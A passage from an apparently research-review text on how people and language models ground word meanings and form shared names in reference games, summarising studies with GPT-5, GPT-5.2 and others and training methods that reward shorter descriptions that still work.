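If individuals differ this much, something else may settle what a word means. DeVault, Oved and Stone (2006) argue in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* that a community's practice does. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech. When he asks "Is that an elm?", he is still asking about elms, because he relies on people who do know the difference. He can use the word with its usual meaning even if he has never seen an elm, could not recognise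 one, and knows no description that fits only elms.

So a system does not need its own perceptual connection to use a word meaningfully. DeVault and colleagues argue that such a connection is also not enough. Their example is COREF, a program that helps a user pick out shapes on a screen. It counted a rectangle as a square if its length divided by its width was at most 1 + ε, where ε allowed for measurement error. In one exchange, it called a rectangle a square. When the user objected that there was no square, COREF ignored the objection and then said that the square was solid.

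People get shapes wrong too, so DeVault and colleagues do not hold the mistake itself against COREF. What disqualifies it, in their view, is that it did nothing about the correction. They call the missing ability societal grounding, and set two conditions for it:

- **A link to the thing.** The speaker's internal symbol must get its meaning from perceiving the thing, or from hearing someone else use a word for it.
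- **A commitment to stay in line.** The speaker must try to reconcile new evidence, from other people and from perception, with their own beliefs and their way of recognising the thing.

DeVault and colleagues imagine a better COREF that asks, "isn't the solid one a square?", accepts the answer "no" and makes ε smaller. If the shape is 1.1 times as long as it is wide, any ε below 0.1 will exclude it. This is much like the moving boundary in Larsson's account, but for DeVault and colleagues, the program means the same thing by "square" throughout and has become better at recognising squares. Changing the program's test for squares would change the meaning of "square" if the meaning were just that test.

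They say their case rests on intuitions about when a speaker means something. Someone who only wants the program to pick out the right shape could ignore what it really means. But their account explains how a system can give consistent answers and still be wrong about a word, since the standard for correctness lies outside the system.

Deferring to a community in this way does not require a conversation with each user. The first condition lets a speaker borrow a meaning from any competent member, and text written by botanists is arguably as good a source as their speech. The second requires the speaker to respond to evidence when it comes. Someone who reads about elms and then doesn't mention them for a year still means elms by the word. A chatbot could likewise keep the meaning through its training data and later updates, provided it takes users' corrections seriously.

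A system can take what a user says seriously without always accepting it. If a user insists that a beech is an elm, the system should side with the botanists. DeVault and colleagues leave open how a system should decide whether two users mean different things or one of them is mistaken. Some questions also have no expert who can settle them, such as whether seals are graceful or what one user means by a "short" summary.

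### One speaker in one situation

How similar two things seem to people depends on what they are doing. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's similarity judgments change with context. It also cites Robert Nosofsky, who showed in 1986 that a model based on distances can predict these judgments well if the weight of each dimension changes with context.

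Suppose a painter who is mixing reds holds up the strawberry from the earlier example and asks for "something else like this", with a banana and a toy fire engine to choose from. On the average weights, the banana is the better match, with a 21% chance of being the odd one out. If colour counts three times as much as usual and food only a fifth as much, that chance rises to 89%.

A model's concepts of all three objects could match the average person's perfectly, and the model could still hand over the banana. The painter has the same concepts of strawberries and bananas as everyone else, so learning those concepts better would not help. The model needs to find out what the painter wants the object for, perhaps from the paint on the table or by asking.

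## People paired with GPT-5 in reference games

If models already group everyday objects much as people do, a person and a model might settle on a name for an unfamiliar figure as easily as two people do. Two studies from 2026 tested this by having people play reference games with OpenAI's GPT-5 or its successor, GPT-5.2. A third study tested whether the success of paired GPT-5 models depended on a shared history.

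### Fifty rounds of tangrams

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave each pair a grid of ten tangrams that looked roughly like human figures. In each round, the director typed a description of one figure, and the matcher, who could not reply or ask questions, chose a figure. Both players then saw which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had picked. They swapped roles after every round and went through the ten figures five times, for 50 rounds.

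The researchers kept data from 109 students, who did not know whether their partner was a person or GPT-5. The model got the same instructions as the students. The researchers ran it in October 2025 at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers.

| Pair | Correct choices, first and last pass | Words per description, first and last pass | Word overlap with the previous description |
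|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | Between the other two, ending at about 30 | 0.23 → 0.30 |

The human pairs shortened their descriptions, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs had. The copies of GPT-5 became more accurate than the human pairs but barely shortened their descriptions. The mixed pairs improved on all three measures, but on the last pass they were still less accurate than the human pairs had been at the start.

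Shortening a description lowers the overlap score, so part of the model pairs' lead comes from their not shortening any. The score is the number of different words two descriptions share, divided by the number of different words that appear in either. Suppose a director says "the ice skater with one leg up" and later just "ice skater". The descriptions share two words out of seven, so they score 0.29, although the second only repeats part of the first. A pair who keep repeating the same long description score close to 1.

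GPT-5 also described the figures differently from people. The study used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to classify descriptions as analogies (such as "the ice skater"), geometric, or a mixture of the two. In human pairs, 68% were analogies and 12% were geometric. In model pairs, only 5% were pure analogies, 38% were geometric and 57% were mixtures. When people were paired with GPT-5, about half the descriptions were mixtures, and the rest were split evenly between analogies and geometric descriptions.

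People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, so they may have been trying to adapt. Directors generally kept closer to their pair's last description of a figure if it had worked than if it had failed, but GPT-5 showed no reliable difference when directing a person. Neither player could say "got it", so a correct choice was the only evidence that a description worked, and GPT-5 didn't seem to use that evidence when its partner was a person.

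### A prompt for shorter messages

GPT-5's partners might have struggled only because its messages were long and mentioned many triangles. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues added instructions to the model's prompt to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A typical description began as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of shapes, and ended as "leaping dancer" alone.

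The researchers compared 39 mixed games using this prompt with 39 using the original one and 32 games between people. The new prompt shortened mixed pairs' messages to about the length of human pairs' messages. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt, but both accuracy and word overlap remained well below those of human pairs. Pairs of GPT-5 copies using the new prompt still had almost perfect accuracy, with messages as short as people's.

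So length alone does not explain why mixed pairs fail. The kind of description doesn't explain it either, because with the new prompt 53% of descriptions were analogies and 12% were geometric, much as in human pairs. The prompt also made descriptions more consistent after a success.

The prompt told GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions whether or not its partner had understood them. When people play, "stair climber" works in the sixth round because the matcher has already accepted a longer version. If a matcher never saw a dancer in the figure, cutting the description to "leaping dancer" removes details that might have helped. The experiment shows that copying the form of human messages is not enough, but not how well GPT-5 would do if it shortened only the descriptions its partner had understood.

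More people also mistook the model for a human with the new prompt (59%) than with the original one (12%). Among people paired with a real person, 84% thought their partner was human. A person could therefore keep misunderstanding such a model without suspecting that it was a machine.

### Baskets and free conversation

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs settled on names by talking things over, which Jones and colleagues' players could not do. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let players type as much as they liked. (An LVLM is a large vision–language model, which takes in pictures as well as text.) The director saw twelve pictures of baskets in a fixed order. The matcher had to pick out the same baskets from a set that included a few extras and put them in that order. Each pair played four rounds, with a new order each round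 and the same roles throughout.

The team used GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly. They prompted it to be concise and to check that its partner had understood. Eighty-nine pairs finished the game.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Correct in first round | Average change per round | Words in first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | Fewest |
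| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | About 3 times as many as two people |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | About twice as many as two people |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (could be chance) | Most |

Human pairs again shortened their descriptions and made fewer mistakes. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent", with the matcher supplying part of the name. Another pair, trying to tell two similar baskets apart, referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". Because that phrase doesn't describe the basket, only someone who remembered the work could tell which one it meant.

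When a person directed GPT-5.2, the person often did most of the adapting. One director described a basket as a front-facing rabbit with red eyes. GPT-5.2 placed it and asked whether it was the one with little feet. The director then began mentioning the feet, and by the fourth round said only "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed the rabbit "with red eyes and little feet", adding back a detail the director had dropped. The basket was distinctive enough that the pair hardly needed to check it.

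Accuracy fell most when GPT-5.2 directed a person. In one game, the matcher pointed out that two bucket-shaped baskets fitted the description, and GPT-5.2 explained that it meant the darker one with the narrower band. The matcher chose correctly. In the second round, the matcher identified the same basket again, but only after another string of questions about where the band was and whether it had a zigzag pattern, so the pair had saved no effort. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead of the bucket-shaped one. In the fourth, it described a basket that the matcher had already placed, and when the matcher said so, GPT-5.2 replied that this was correct.

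The repairs in the first two rounds worked, and the later errors had a different cause. Zeng and colleagues report that after the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. A matcher who perfectly understands a description of the wrong basket still makes a mistake, so the fall of 15 points a round overstates how far shared meaning broke down. But in the last two rounds, GPT-5.2 also increasingly used new words for baskets it had already described, which gave the matcher less to recognise.

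People paired with GPT-5.2 noticed that their collaboration was not getting better. Matchers rated its improvement at 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.9 for those paired with another person. Some people working with GPT-5.2 stopped asking questions after their first attempts failed.

Zeng and colleagues then ran more games between models, though only one or two of each kind. With a simpler prompt, accuracy still fell from 100% to 75%. Turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning may have prevented the decline. At the low, medium and high settings, accuracy in the fourth round was 92%, 92% and 100%, compared with 77% in the main experiment. They stress that accuracy did not rise steadily and see no sign of common ground. But a pair that starts above 90% has little room to improve, and one misplaced basket lowers its accuracy by eight points.

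Pairs of different models did worse than pairs of the same model. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 50% right in the fourth round, whichever directed. When GPT-5.2 directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell from 25% in the first round to 8% in the last, but it rose from 33% to 63% when Claude directed. These figures are rough because there were so few games, but they suggest that mixed pairs can have trouble even when both partners are AI models.

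### Why model pairs succeeded in one study and declined in the other

Copies of GPT-5 rose to 99% with tangrams, while copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% with baskets. Researchers from both teams investigated this difference in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 five-round basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Half the games used a general instruction to be informative but concise, much like the one in the first basket study. The other half used blunt instructions like those in Jones and colleagues' second experiment, such as an instruction to use one or two words in later rounds.

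| Model | Words per round, general instruction | Words per round, explicit orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | About 465 |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | About 173 |

Given explicit instructions, GPT-5.5 cut its descriptions from about five descriptive words per basket to fewer than three, with names such as "bunny red eye", and still got 97.5% right. Its later names used no new words. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but its accuracy fell to 92.5% in the last round. Some names, such as "dark round basket", fitted more than one basket.

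The joint team concludes that the earlier studies disagreed because they used different styles of prompt. Prompt style convincingly explains the length of the descriptions, but the studies had never really disagreed about length, since Jones and colleagues' model pairs didn't shorten their descriptions either until the prompt told them to. The studies differed on accuracy, which was high with both prompts in the new games, so something other than prompt style must have kept it from declining.

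A likely cause is the models' access to pictures from earlier rounds. In the first basket study, GPT-5.2 had the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, because a human player could no longer see them either. But a person can remember the pictures, while a model has only what is in its context window. The order of the baskets changed every round, so an old message about "basket 3" could mislead a model that no longer had the matching picture. This may be why GPT-5.2 described baskets in the wrong order. In the new games, the context included both the text and the pictures from earlier rounds.

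The two original studies differed in other ways that could have mattered:

- **Feedback.** The tangram players learned the right answer after every description. The basket players got feedback only after a whole round.
- **Roles.** Each copy of GPT-5 both gave and received descriptions of the tangrams. Each copy of GPT-5.2 did only one or the other.
- **Reasoning.** GPT-5 had some, and GPT-5.2 had none. The small follow-up suggests that this affected accuracy.
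- **Free chat.** This is the least likely cause, because the models could also chat in the new games and stayed accurate.

### Comparing partners with strangers

When two models are accurate and repeat words, they could have built up a set of names together, or they might have chosen the same words anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with a comparison that removes the shared history and keeps almost everything else the same.

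The study started with recordings of 42 pairs of people identifying tangrams on a board of 20. Then 45 pairs of GPT-5 models played a typed version of the game. Either player could ask or answer questions, and the two swapped roles after each correct guess. GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting and had access to the words and pictures from earlier rounds.

Suppose Ann and Ben have come to call a figure "the dinosaur", while Carla and Dan call it "the batman". The researchers combined one player's part of a round with a stranger's part of a similar round, for example Ann's with Dan's. Ann and Dan both know the figure but have never discussed it with each other. If Ann and Ben share words only because the figure suggests them, Ann and Dan should share about as many.

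The two rounds have to be comparable. They must concern the same figure and come from nearly the same stage of each game, never more than two rounds apart. Where possible, they also had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Among the rounds that qualified, a program chose the one with the lowest score for mismatch. In its strictest version, the score was

1.5 · |Δround| + |Δturns| + |Δdirector's turns| + |Δmatcher's turns|,

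where Δ is the difference between the two rounds. A candidate one round later, with one extra turn by the matcher, scores 1.5 + 1 + 0 + 1, or 3.5. One from exactly the same stage, with an extra turn by each player, scores 0 + 2 + 1 + 1, or 4. The program would take the first.

The researchers then counted how many turns contained at least one phrase that both players used, treating close variants such as "angular piece" and "angular shape" as the same. Among human partners, about one turn in five did. The odds were 6.85 times higher than for people who had never played together, which implies about one turn in 28 for those strangers. Among GPT-5 models, the share was nearly the same whether they had played together (97.9%) or not (98.2%).

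One reason is that the copies share the same training and so tend to pick the same words for the same figure. Another is that GPT-5's turns were longer, averaging about 59 words compared with about seven for people. If each word had a 6.5% chance of producing a match, a seven-word turn would contain at least one match 38% of the time, and a 59-word turn 98% of the time. The 6.5% is invented, but the example shows how long descriptions can push the measure near its maximum even if shared history contributes nothing.

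That limit also weakens the result, because when 98% of strangers' turns already contain a match, a shared history can hardly add more, even if the models are using it. A second measure, which counted how much the players reused, showed slightly more reuse between real GPT-5 partners in the middle rounds. So history may have made some difference, though far less than it did for people.

Repeated figures provide stronger evidence. People's descriptions fell from 29 words on the first mention to 15 on the second, while GPT-5's went from 72 to 69. The instructions did not ask people to be brief either. GPT-5 found the right figure in 95% of rounds, but it failed more often later in the game, when it had more history to draw on. It also had fewer chances to settle on a name, because sessions ended as soon as a model revealed a figure's hidden label. Each figure came up 1.7 times on average, compared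 with 3.9 for people.

Older models show even more clearly that a good score doesn't require a shared understanding. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, used PhotoBook, a game in which each player has a few photographs and the two must work out which ones they both have. Copies of GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to people's 16.6, while GPT-4o-mini scored 13.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 12.6. But people used about five words per turn over 74 turns, and GPT-4.1 used about 55 over 15. GPT-4.1 also tended to copy its partner's answers, which raised its score whenever the two players happened to need the same answers, without either having to understand the other's photographs.

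### Models as overhearers

The models took part in these games. If taking part is what matters, a model that only reads a conversation should have trouble with the names used in it, as Schober and Clark's human overhearers did. Overhearers who listened from the start placed about 80% of the figures correctly in the first round and 90% by the fourth, while those who joined late placed only 68% to 73% correctly.

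In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on transcripts of ten pairs of students matching pictures of dogs and baskets. The models could not have seen the recordings in training because they were made in 2001 and never published. The students had made no mistakes, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, and the four smaller or openly available models mostly did worse.

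None of the seven models improved consistently as they read more rounds by the same pair. Telling GPT-4o the right answers after each round made no reliable difference, and giving it all four transcripts at once lowered its accuracy by 14 to 26 points from the second round on. It did better with dogs when it got one description at a time, so part of its difficulty was following a long transcript.

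A later study, *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025), had a very different result. The researchers gave four openly available models transcripts of tangram games among two to six people, one description at a time, and revealed after each description which figure it referred to. Without earlier rounds, the models did little better than guessing among the twelve figures. With the same group's earlier rounds, they reached about 80% accuracy. With other groups' earlier rounds, they reached only 30% to 50%, so the gain came from learning the group's own names for the figures and not just from practice. When the researchers removed the earlier mentions of a figure, accuracy on that figure was low again.

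These models had learned private names without speaking to anyone. The silent companions in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment did something similar, since they too could see which figure each name went with. So a model can learn a name that other people have agreed on from a labelled record of their conversation, without taking part in it.

But the people who read the same transcripts did fairly well from the first description, without any history. The models needed examples to make matches that people could often make at once. The models may have been matching new descriptions to earlier ones whose answers they knew, without seeing how the figure resembled the thing it was named after.

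### Why a person and GPT-5 do worse together

Jones and colleagues suggest that models write at length because it takes them no effort. People get tired of typing and reading, so they have a reason to look for shorter names. This fits the long descriptions in all three studies. It also fits *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), in which training that took the effort of communicating into account produced short shared names. But mixed pairs stayed inaccurate even when GPT-5's messages were as short as a person's, so the lack of effort can be only part of the explanation.

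A second possibility is that people and models interpret the figures differently. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of people and varying numbers of Qwen2.5-VL models described a single tangram over 40 rounds with random partners. When one member in eight was a model, the group settled on likenesses such as a sitting rabbit, and about 80% of expressions compared the tangram to something in the real world. When three in four were models, that share was 5%, and the common words were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

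Members of both kinds of group agreed among themselves about equally well by the end, but the two kinds of group settled on very different descriptions. Groups in which a third or half of the members were models agreed less than groups of people alone. The models' descriptions were more alike from the start and their wording changed less, so in groups with many models, most of the change came from the people. People and models can therefore converge, but the result depends on which of them are in the majority. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were but did not test whether anyone could use them to find a figure.

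Some models also have trouble recognising what people see. In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) tested six programs that match text to images on people's first descriptions of twelve tangrams. The programs picked the right figure 15% to 39% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. These programs are much simpler than GPT-5, but their results show how hard it can be to connect "lady facing right" with a black silhouette.

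Different ways of seeing the figures cannot be the whole explanation either. On the first pass through Jones and colleagues' tangrams, two copies of GPT-5 got 56% right and a person paired with GPT-5 got 54%. If the copies saw the same things in the figures, it hardly helped them at first. They did better than the mixed pair only on the second pass, when they reached 86%.

By then, the copies had a record of long descriptions with the correct answers attached, and a partner likely to use nearly the same words again. The matcher could look for the old description without having to see anything in the figure. A person paired with GPT-5 breaks this method by rewording and shortening the descriptions. The person also cannot use it when matching, because few people can remember a 58-word description of triangles. This explanation fits Tan and colleagues' results and the fall in accuracy when GPT-5.2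 lacked the old pictures. Nobody has tested it directly, for example by rewording one model's messages before they reach the other.

GPT-5's insensitivity to earlier success would make matters worse, because a person can't rely on a name that the director may drop after it has worked. But Jones and colleagues found this insensitivity in an exploratory analysis, and accuracy remained low when the new prompt corrected it. It probably contributes to the failure without being the main cause.

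Mixed pairs also have trouble finding their mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person tells a model which of 24 pieces to place. When instructions went from very detailed to vague, the model's errors rose from 0% to 77%. Its uncertainty, measured by asking it how likely each piece was, also rose, from roughly that of choosing among four equally likely pieces to that of choosing among sixteen. But GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. When similar pieces caused the confusion, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' stated uncertainty barely changed.

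The person often cannot make up for this. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded moves to 210 people in five groups. The group that saw the model's usual messages but not the board accepted 78% of the wrong moves. A message that repeats "the pink piece" looks like evidence of understanding, much like the "yeah" in the maze game. Another group saw messages that described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about the moves the researchers knew were wrong. That group accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. Expressing doubt based on the model's own estimates did not bring this benefit, because those estimates were poor at identifying the wrong moves.

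The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.5, which played the basket game only with copies of itself and handled single turns from recorded puzzle games. The results for people playing live with a model come from GPT-5 in October 2025 and from GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer words than GPT-5.2 under the same general instruction, so later models may also do better with people. A fair test would let them reason, see the earlier pictures, and play with a person who is free to interrupt.

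## Chat assistants that presume they have understood, and training to change this

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied three collections of conversations to find out which side checks that the two understand each other. Two collections recorded people using OpenAI's models outside the laboratory: WildChat, whose users got free access in return for sharing their chats, and logs from Bing Chat. In the third, MultiWOZ, both sides were human, and one person played an automated assistant.

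The team sorted turns by what they contributed to mutual understanding, and called these contributions grounding acts.

| Purpose | Grounding act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving on | Acknowledgement | "I see" |
| Moving on | Follow-up, which builds on something already understood | "Can you make the story longer?" |
| Settling a doubt | Clarification | "Do you want a story, or a plan for one?" |
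| Settling a doubt | Over-response, which gives more than the person asked for | A plan and a sample story together |
| Dealing with a failure | Repair | "I wanted JavaScript, not Python" |
| Dealing with a failure | Reformulation | The same request in other words |
| Dealing with a failure | Restart | Leaving the chat and making the request again in a new one |

GPT-4o-mini did the labelling, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those the researchers gave to a sample of 30 conversations.

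Users clarified in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the models. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so this difference doesn't show that the models asked too little. But the human assistants' tasks, such as booking a hotel, may have needed less clarification than the open-ended requests people bring to a chatbot.

Follow-ups are better evidence that the models differ from human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The models also over-responded in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants.

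Users corrected a misunderstanding or rephrased a request in up to 23% of their turns with models, compared with up to 7% with human assistants. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with a new version of a request they had made in the previous half hour.

Users who had just dealt with a failure were also more likely to deal with another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a failure was 12% at the start and 30% if the previous turn had also dealt with one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but some requests may simply be harder than others. Suppose one request in five is hard, and users correct 40% of the replies to hard requests and 5% of the rest. They will then correct 12% of first replies (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05). Most of those corrections come from hard requests, so after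 one correction the chance of another is 28%, even though the first failure did not cause the second. An early correction is therefore a useful warning, but we cannot tell from the logs whether preventing the first failure would have prevented the later ones.

To test more models, the team built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. Some messages, such as "I need to remove a heart", call for a clarifying question, some call for a follow-up question, and others, such as a precise programming request, call for neither. The models, which included OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 23% of the time on average. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was, so they scored about as well as a model that never asked anything.

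The benchmark's standard for a good reply is debatable. The expected response to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question, although many people would rather have a list of common causes. The models tested are also long out of date.

Larger models have become better at following a user's corrections. *Conversational Grounding*, a summary of work by Biswesh Mohapatra, Justine Cassell and colleagues from the GPT-4 period, describes a test with pairs of handwritten replies. One reply took account of an earlier correction or cancellation, and the other was just as fluent but ignored it. A model passed if it assigned the first reply a higher probability. GPT-4 did well, while smaller models tended to favour agreeing with the user even when the conversation had moved on. But noticing that a correction is needed is harder than following one, and even GPT-5.5 seldom asked for clarification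 in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle.

### Why training can discourage questions

In an earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in how developers train models. They took 300 conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation. They gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to each of that person's turns and had it write the next message. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked whether she meant a head girl. GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her on the responsibility.

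Overall, GPT-3.5 produced 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people did, and it seldom produced them in the same places. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. For follow-up questions, the model's kappa with people averaged 0.11. Two people's choices in the emotional-support conversations had an average kappa of about 0.38, so people also differ over when to ask.

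The team then trained an openly available model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it repeatedly. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate good replies, which did not change how closely it agreed with people on when to use grounding acts. In the second, it learned from pairs of replies in which one was marked as better. The longer this preference training went on, the less the model agreed with people. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of its messages to 16%. Clarifications were already rare before preference training, and their rise from 0.5% to 0.9% could be due to chance. In a second set of models, based on Llama 7B, preference training reduced both the number of grounding acts and their agreement with people.

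The preference data probably explain this. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones, so the training rewarded replies without questions slightly more often. These figures include every kind of question, such as "Would you like to know more?", so they are only indirect evidence about clarifying questions.

Judging replies one at a time can produce such a bias even if the judges are sensible. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of herself for a conference. One reply guesses what she wants and deserves 6 out of 10. Another asks how long the biography should be and whether to mention her earlier career. A judge who sees only that reply might give it 3, because it contains no biography. The user's answer would have led to a biography worth 9, but nobody rates that biography. Judging whole conversations would give the question credit for the result,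 but a person or a model playing the user would first have to answer it.

Instructions alone did not fix the problem. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, the share of its emotional-support messages with a follow-up rose from 11% to 42%, well above the 28% for people. Clarifications rose from none to 1.2%, but not at the points in the conversations where people had asked for clarification.

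### Telling a model to shorten its names

Asking questions is only one way to reach an agreement. A model that describes the same thing repeatedly could also settle on a name, as people do. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested how much instruction this takes. Five models described four similar photographs to GPT-4 over six rounds, with one of four prompts:

- **The rules of the game only.** No model shortened its descriptions, and those of GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 grew longer.
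- **An instruction to give no more information than necessary.** GPT-4 and Claude shortened their descriptions but kept changing the words.
- **An instruction to make descriptions shorter each time.** Gemini now did so too, but all three models still changed the words.
- **The same instruction, plus an order to reuse earlier words and then keep the shortest version.** All three settled on short, stable names.

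The two other models mostly repeated themselves, whatever the prompt. Hua and Artzi measured changes of wording by counting the words a description added or replaced, ignoring those it dropped. By this measure, shortening "the ice skater with one leg up" to "ice skater" scores zero, the best possible score, because it adds no new words. The overlap score that Jones and colleagues used would have penalised this change.

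The final prompt explicitly describes what people do without being told, and it helps only in this kind of game. An assistant discussing a contract shouldn't make every message shorter than the last, so Hua and Artzi doubt that better prompts will solve the problem.

### Changing the weights during the game

Prompts leave a model's weights as they are. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, built a listener that changed its weights after every description. It started as a program for captioning photographs. In each game, a person described one of four similar pictures, such as four cats, and the program chose a picture and then found out which was correct. It adjusted its weights to increase

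log P(u | o) + log P(o | u) − penalty,

where u is the person's description and o is the correct picture. The first term makes the description more probable as a caption for that picture. The second makes the picture more probable, given the description, than the other three.

An example with invented numbers shows why both terms matter. Suppose the program gives "fluffy black cat" a probability of 0.02 as a caption for each of the four cats, so it can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. Doubling all four probabilities improves the first term but leaves that chance at 25%. Raising only the correct cat's probability, to 0.06, increases the chance to 0.06 / 0.12, or 50%.

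The penalty guards against forgetting. Training on a few descriptions of cats could distort the program's captions for everything else, so the penalty applies when its captions for unrelated photographs change. Accuracy on other sets of pictures fell by 10% without the penalty and by 2% with it. The program was also trained on earlier descriptions from the same game. To prepare for shorter names, it split long descriptions into phrases, so that "two men are sitting on a bench" also provided "two men" and "a bench" as training examples.

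When 57 people directed the program, its accuracy rose from 37% to 93% over six rounds. The researchers later gave the same descriptions to a copy whose weights stayed fixed, and it did little better than guessing throughout. So at least part of the improvement came from changes in the program, not just from people finding words that the original program already understood. People shortened their descriptions only once the program began to succeed, as one would expect if they were waiting for evidence that it understood.

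The original program was poor at telling these pictures apart, so it had a lot of room to improve. Current models recognise ordinary photographs far better, and changing their weights for each user would be expensive. So later work has mostly trained models in advance to adapt using the text in their context window.

### Learning from television scripts

One way to do this is to train a model on many examples of people shortening their names for things. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used a program to find places in 2,000 television scripts where characters mentioned something at length and later referred to it more briefly. They turned these into about 11,000 pairs in which the preferred version used the short name and the rejected one repeated the long one.

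Training on those pairs alone might have taught the model to be brief from the start, when its listener wouldn't yet understand what it meant. Another 10,000 pairs therefore trained it to prefer the full description when first mentioning something. The model also learned to produce a special marker before mentioning something again, which helped it distinguish repeat mentions from first ones.

The researchers tested the trained models with a word game. The model described one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming it, and GPT-4o-mini guessed the object. Over six rounds, the trained version of Gemma 2 shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained version of Llama 3.1 shortened its messages by 14%. Both models' wording also became more consistent, and GPT-4o-mini guessed more accurately. People who played the game ended with messages of about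 17 characters, but this figure excludes the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, perhaps because they had misread the instructions.

The training transferred from television dialogue to a game the models had never played, with almost no loss of general ability. But the scripts showed how people usually talk without explaining why they shorten a name, and the training pairs didn't mark whether the listener had understood. A model trained this way might drop a detail that its partner still needs, as GPT-5 could when Jones and colleagues told it to keep shortening its descriptions. Hua and colleagues point out that speakers sometimes need to return to a longer description when a listener is confused.

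### Rewarding the shortest description that works

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Saujas Vaduguru and colleagues made the listener's understanding part of the training. They had two models play many games together. At each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target picture, and the listener guessed the picture from each one separately. The training then favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess.

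Let V be the set of four attempts, c the target, l(t) the listener's guess in attempt t, and |u(t)| the number of words in the description. The winning attempt is

t* = argmin |u(t)|, over the attempts in V where l(t) = c,

which means the successful attempt with the fewest words. It then forms a training pair with every attempt that was longer or failed:

{(t*, t) : |u(t)| > |u(t*)| or l(t) ≠ c}.

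The speaker learns to make the winner of each pair more probable than the loser. The researchers chose pairs because combining success and brevity into a single score would have required deciding how many words a correct guess is worth.

Suppose the speaker happens to produce the same four descriptions of a tangram in the first round and again in the fourth.

| Description | Words | First round | Fourth round |
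|---|---|---|---|
| "someone on their knees facing left" | 6 | Correct | Correct |
| "kneeling person with triangle tail" | 5 | Correct | Correct |
| "kneeling person" | 2 | Wrong | Correct |
| "person" | 1 | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first round, the five-word description wins. By the fourth, the listener has seen which figure the earlier descriptions referred to, so "kneeling person" is enough and wins. The rule favours shorter names later in the game because the listener can then identify the figure from them, although the rule does not refer to rounds or earlier names.

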